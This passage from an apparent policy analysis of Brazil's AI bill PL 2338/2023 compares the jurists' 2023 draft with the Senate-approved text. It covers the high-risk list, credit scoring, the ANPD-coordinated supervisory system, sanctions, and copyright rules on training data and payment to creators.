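The 2023 bill let one central authority add uses to both the banned and high-risk lists, but required it to consult the relevant sectoral regulator and the public first. Articles 15 and 16 of the approved text give the SIA power over the high-risk list only, and let sectoral regulators settle the technical details in their own fields. The central authority publishes the combined list.

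Gomes defended an open list against senators who wanted tighter limits. He argued that a fixed list would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky products were not on it. His first point closely resembles Pontes's own warning that a technical change can make a low-risk use dangerous.

He did give the critics more control over the process. Regulators must explain the consequences of a new classification, consider companies' practical difficulties, provide a transition period and hear the industries affected. A company can petition its regulator if it thinks its system is not high-risk. Data Privacy Brasil considered it crucial that regulators kept the power to add uses, and reported pressure to weaken that power, which the federal government may have supported.

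### A credit-scoring model under both texts

In October 2023, Mendes said that an AI system for credit scoring, such as one a bank uses to score loan applicants, could be riskier than one that classifies pictures of animals. Article 17 of the 2023 bill listed credit scoring by name.

Under that bill, the applicant could have obtained an explanation and human review. The model would have needed testing, logs and an impact assessment with public conclusions, and the bank would have needed bias controls and staff who could override the score. Before using the system, the applicant could have learned which categories of personal data it used and what part humans played in the decision. After a refusal, the applicant could have corrected wrong data and challenged conclusions based on unreliable methods.

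The approved text does not list credit scoring as high-risk. The bank may assess the model's risk but does not have to, and it has no automatic duty to adopt the high-risk measures or carry out an impact assessment. It must tell the applicant that AI is in use, protect personal data and avoid unlawful discrimination. The applicant has no right under this text to an explanation or human review. Brazil's 2018 data protection law still lets people ask for a review of fully automated credit decisions, but it does not require a human to do the review.

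The model could still become high-risk. Article 14 covers systems that decide access to essential private services, and an applicant could argue that credit is one. That argument is difficult because the 2023 bill listed credit scoring separately from essential services, and the Senate kept only the entry for essential services. A more promising route is for regulators to add credit scoring under Article 15, whose criteria include material damage and discriminatory bias. The bank would then have to meet the duties in Article 18, and its applicants would gain the rights in Article 6.

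Credit scoring was no longer on the high-risk list by May 2024, when Idec called its absence a gap in Gomes's text. Gomes did not mention it when he read out his reasons in December. He thanked the banking federation Febraban for its support, but that is not enough to show that banks asked for the change.

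## The supervisory system and the copyright rules

Regulators would decide much of what the approved bill leaves open, such as deadlines for explanations and the addition of high-risk uses. The Senate gave that job to a network of existing bodies coordinated by the ANPD. Mendes had argued publicly for a similar arrangement before Gomes wrote his first text. On copyright, the Senate moved away from the jurists' draft, and record companies, publishers and artists can claim much more credit for the result than anyone at IDP.

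### From a central authority to a hybrid system

PL 21/2020, the Chamber's lighter bill, left AI to the existing regulator of each sector, as Gomes noted in his June 2024 report. The jurists wanted one body in charge. Article 32 of the 2023 bill required the federal executive to designate a "competent authority", and Article 33 made it the central body for applying the law and issuing rules. The authority could inspect companies, punish them and hear petitions from people whose complaints a company had left unresolved. Before issuing a rule, it had to consult the public and analyse its likely impact.

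Sectoral regulators had a smaller role in Pacheco's bill. Article 34 required them to coordinate with the authority, which had to maintain a permanent forum for communicating with them. It gave them no new powers over AI and did not specify whose rule would prevail in a conflict.

Mendes nevertheless described the proposal as a hybrid system when she presented it to the CTIA in October 2023. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she argued that Brazil needed central coordination to harmonise the law's principles and rights, as well as its sectoral agencies. Bioni said the authority would take a panoramic view and set minimum standards for every sector, such as basic duties of information, and each sectoral regulator could then build on them. He also accepted that the bill should define more clearly how the authority would account for its own decisions.

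The word "hybrid" fits Gomes's later text better than the one Mendes was presenting. His preliminary text came six months after the hearing, so she could have influenced him, but others wanted much the same thing. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023) presented the ANPD as a key authority for AI regulation. The ANPD (2024) then claimed that its preliminary study had laid the basis for a hybrid system. Because Bioni and the ANPD are also on record with similar views, Mendes's testimony is weak evidence that she caused the change, and she did not testify on the centre's behalf.

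### How the SIA divides the work

Gomes's April 2024 text put agencies such as Anatel, the telecoms regulator, and the Central Bank under a coordinating authority that the executive would choose. The ANPD argued that it was the best candidate, and by late November Gomes had named it coordinator of the SIA in his *Complementação de Voto*. He revised the bill twice more before the Senate voted, so some details may have changed, but the ANPD kept the role.

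The November text gives the SIA four parts. The ANPD coordinates the system. Sectoral regulators make and enforce AI rules in the fields that other laws already assign to them. A permanent council for regulatory cooperation, CRIA, works with regulators and civil society, produces studies and suggests actions. A committee of experts and scientists, CECIA, provides technical guidance. The executive decides which bodies join.

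The ANPD, in collaboration with the other members, issues binding general rules on what companies must publish about their AI systems, how they carry out impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. Sectoral regulators write the specific rules for their fields, within the limits of the general ones. The bill also makes the ANPD the "residual regulator", with full power to make rules, inspect and punish in economic activities that have no regulator of their own.

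The health regulator would therefore be the main supervisor of a hospital's diagnostic software, although the ANPD's general rules would govern the software's impact assessment. Software that ranks job applicants has no obvious sectoral regulator, so the ANPD would probably supervise it alone.

Members of the SIA must pass on anything that may concern competition law to CADE, Brazil's competition authority. If CADE has concrete signs of an offence, it can order developers of high-risk systems to open their training, validation and test data.

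### Sanctions

The penalties in the November text are nearly the same as in the 2023 bill. They include a warning, a fine, publication of the offence, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) for up to five years, suspension of the system and a ban on processing certain databases. A company that supplies or uses a prohibited system faces at least a fine and a partial or total suspension of its activities. Regulators can also act before a case ends if they fear irreparable harm.

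Under the 2023 bill, a company's fine could reach 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, with a ceiling of R$50 million per offence. The November text inserts an "or" before the 2%, which makes it unclear whether the ceiling still applies to companies. For a group with R$10 billion in Brazilian revenue, the maximum fine could be either R$50 million or R$200 million, depending on the reading. The insertion looks like a drafting slip, but a large company would have good reason to litigate it.

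Two changes were clearly deliberate. Sectoral regulators can now impose sanctions in their own fields, a power the 2023 bill reserved for the central authority. Public bodies can now receive every penalty except a fine.

Companies worried about being penalized twice for the same conduct. Amin, in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed that regulators should not add AI penalties to those under data protection or consumer law. Gomes had rejected a similar amendment from Senator Izalci Lucas. Gomes's text allows both penalties but requires regulators to take into account any final penalty that the company has already received for the same act.

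### Objections to the design

Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Catholic university PUC-SP, thinks the ANPD has too much power over other regulators. In slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, she asked deputies to guarantee the "sovereignty" of the sectoral agencies and to revise the articles on impact assessment, certification and the public database of high-risk systems, among others. Senator Mara Gabrilli had raised a narrower version of the problem in 2024. She wanted companies under a sectoral regulator to report each serious incident and register each high-risk system only once. Gomes accepted her amendment in part and strengthened the sectoral regulators' role in both procedures.

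That deals with duplicate paperwork better than with conflicting rules. One clause of the November text limits the ANPD's binding general rules to the three subjects, while the next lets it issue general rules on AI without a stated limit. A sectoral regulator and the ANPD could each cite the text to support opposing positions. In its *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025), Data Privacy Brasil asks how the ANPD's role as residual regulator fits with its power to set parameters for everyone else, and how the law could reduce its discretion.

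The longest chapter of Data Privacy Brasil's October 2025 proposals for improving the bill, at about 20 pages, covers the SIA. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) credits the proposals to its own team of researchers, so they are not evidence of a joint position with IDP, even though the two organisations' founders and directors had worked together on the jurists' draft.

The federal audit court, TCU, warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation, and asked for rules that regulators could adjust quickly. Gomes recorded the warning in his June report. His November text lets regulators set lighter requirements for small companies and start-ups, and it relies on existing bodies, which should cost the state less than a new agency. CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that steers Brazil's internet policy, adds that systems outside the high-risk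 and generative categories have few duties, some of which other laws already impose. These points address the concern well for a small company with a low-risk product, but less well for a company that sells the same high-risk system to banks and hospitals and must follow two sets of specific rules.

The ANPD's capacity is harder to judge. The authority has an obvious interest in arguing that it should lead, but the argument is reasonable because many AI systems process personal data and would fall under its supervision anyway. The bill also lets it accredit outside bodies to assess and audit systems. However, its residual role is large and covers recruitment software and probably most developers of general-purpose models, which are some of the hardest systems to inspect. The ANPD would need technical staff for that work regardless of how much the sectoral regulators did, and the bill does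 not provide them.

The choice of authority also raised a constitutional problem, because in Brazil only the president can propose a law that creates federal executive bodies, and the Supreme Court has applied this rule to laws that give such bodies new duties. In 2018 President Michel Temer vetoed the part of the data protection law that created the ANPD on this ground, then created it himself by provisional measure. The jurists' draft and Gomes's April text avoided the problem by letting the executive choose the authority. Because the bill began in the Senate, naming the ANPD left it open to challenge, even if the president signed it.

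A bill from the president could answer the objection about who may propose these duties. CGI.br has commented on a separate AI governance bill, PL 6.237/2025, which would do so if the government sent it and Congress passes it. CGI.br does not name the bill's author, so its comments do not establish whether the government sent it. The bill also provides for a body called CRIA, this time a committee on regulation and innovation. CGI.br supports the ANPD as coordinator and wants a seat on CRIA.

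### The jurists' exception for text and data mining

Training a model on books, songs or news articles normally involves copying them. Article 42 of the 2023 bill allowed research and journalism organisations, museums, archives and libraries to copy protected works for text and data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections. They could copy only as much as they needed, and not simply to reproduce or display the work. The use also could not compete with the work's normal exploitation or unjustifiably harm the owner's economic interests.

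Another paragraph of Article 42 covered "other analytical activities" in AI systems and did not limit who could carry them out. A commercial developer with lawful access to the works could plausibly have relied on this paragraph, but would still have had to show that its model did not compete with those works. Article 42 did not require developers to pay anyone or disclose what they used, and it gave authors no right to refuse.

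Pacheco's accompanying statement justified the article on the grounds that data should be a common good and circulate for machine training, without harming copyright owners. The article is among the innovation measures, which Mariana Valente's subgroup was responsible for. Like the rest of the draft, it is not evidence of a CEDIS-IDP policy.

### Articles 62 to 66

The Senate kept a narrow copyright exception and set accompanying rules on disclosure, refusal and payment. *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the approved articles, which differ in several ways from Gomes's November version.

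| | Bill of May 2023 | Late November 2024 | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of works used | None | Public summary of works used in training | Public summary covering all stages of development, subject to trade secrets |
| Mining without permission | Research, journalism, museums, archives and libraries, plus other analytical uses | Same institutions and educational ones, for non-commercial purposes | Journalism removed and archives limited to public ones |
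| Right to refuse | None | Yes, as later regulation provides | Yes, with no reference to regulation |
| Payment | None | Only if the system is available commercially; start-ups may pay later | No commercial condition and no deferral for start-ups |

Most of Gomes's December changes eased the bill's requirements for companies, but his copyright changes mainly favoured creators. The main concession to developers was the protection of trade secrets. This could be a large concession, because a company may argue that the make-up of its training data is a trade secret.

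Suppose a company trains a commercial model on a Brazilian novelist's books. Under the bill, the company must include the books in its public summary, and the novelist can forbid their use. If she allows it, she can negotiate payment alone or through a collective body, or let the company use the books for free. The payment must depend on the company's size and on whether the model's output competes with the originals. If she forbids the use only after training, the company can still owe her damages.

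A university can mine the same books without permission if it has lawful access, has no commercial purpose and does not harm her economic interests. It loses the exception if it is linked to a for-profit company that supplies AI systems. The November text expressly stated that permitted uses required no payment. The approved Article 65 omits this, so a university would have to rely on a court reading Articles 63 and 65 together.

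Foreign authors who live outside Brazil receive payment only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Article 66 also requires AI systems to respect the personality rights of people whose image or voice they use. None of the five articles specifies whether the duties cover a model that a company trains abroad and sells in Brazil. This is a serious omission because most of the leading models fit that description.

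### The campaign for payment

Organisations in music, film, publishing, drama and journalism asked for these rules in a letter to senators on 8 April 2024. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record companies' association, published the letter. The organisations wanted the bill to protect the rights of creators and performers, and pointed to the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved the month before. The letter's opening also names the Federal Council of the Brazilian bar association, where Mendes chaired the digital law commission in October 2023, but that does not make her or the centre a signatory.

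Their main concern was generative AI, because its developers use very large collections of existing work to produce new text, images and sound, according to Pro-Música Brasil's *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana* (2024). Rosa (2024), the association's president, argued that creators faced well-funded global companies and had only regulation to protect them. Pro-Música Brasil reported that Gomes had received the letter's suggestions. He published his preliminary text 16 days after the letter, and the section on copyright stayed in the bill.

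Artists kept up the pressure until the vote. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that some of them were in the Senate on 10 December. Paula Lavigne, president of the artists' association Procure Saber, spoke for the campaign in Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. The sequence is much clearer here than for supervision, because an identifiable group asked for protections that the jurists had not proposed, and the rapporteur's text came to include them.

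### The case against the copyright rules

Senator Mecias de Jesus tried to remove the payment duty on 2 December 2024, arguing that it would discourage investment and innovation. His amendment would also have let any developer with lawful access copy works for "computational data analysis". The term and some of the conditions closely follow Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021, which permits commercial data mining.

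A year earlier, Juliano Maranhão had told senators on the committee that a large foundation model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though he was not discussing payment for training data. He also said Brazil could lead in models for Portuguese. He wanted the law to help investors, and thought the courts should work out who owns AI-generated works before Congress legislated on it.

Article 65 may work against that ambition. A developer must pay for Brazilian works but not for works by authors in countries without reciprocal protection, so it can save money by using less Brazilian material, which a good Portuguese-language model needs most. Copyright owners can agree to free use and small developers can ask for lower rates, but each agreement takes time to negotiate.

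The argument from access to knowledge concerns researchers and readers more than investors. Mining can reveal patterns in a collection without replacing any of the works in it, so requiring permission may block research that does authors no harm. The approved text allows non-commercial institutions to mine without permission, but the exception is narrow. A newsroom that mines documents for an investigation loses the protection it had in the jurists' draft, and a university laboratory with a corporate parent has none. The creators' best reply is that generative models can produce work that competes with the works used to train them. This is a much stronger reason to make a company selling a music generator pay than to remove journalists from the exception.

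Mendes took no position on payment or mining in her two main statements on the bill from 2023, her October testimony and her December article with Kira. She or another CEDIS-IDP researcher may have written about copyright elsewhere before the vote, but these two statements give no basis for crediting the centre with Articles 62 to 66.

### The copyright section in the Chamber

By July 2026 deputies were discussing whether to remove all or part of the section, according to Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB. She argued that removing it would endanger rights that the constitution and the Berne and Rome conventions protect. CGI.br also wants to keep the section but accepts that Congress could add more detailed rules later.

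Supporters defended the bill's copyright section before deputies in September 2025. One presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados links the disclosure duty to the 1998 copyright law, which already requires anyone who reproduces a work to keep records that let the author check its use. In slides from the Câmara, the Ministry of Culture's copyright secretary argued that leaving the section out would burden companies and users.

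The secretary has a point. Removing the section would not make training free, because the 1998 law generally requires the author's prior permission to copy a work and has no specific exception for text and data mining. Developers would escape the new disclosure and payment duties, but courts would have to decide whether training infringes the 1998 law. Universities and libraries would lose the exception in Article 63. Deputies could keep that article and delete only the duties on companies, which would protect non-commercial research but leave commercial developers with the same legal uncertainty.
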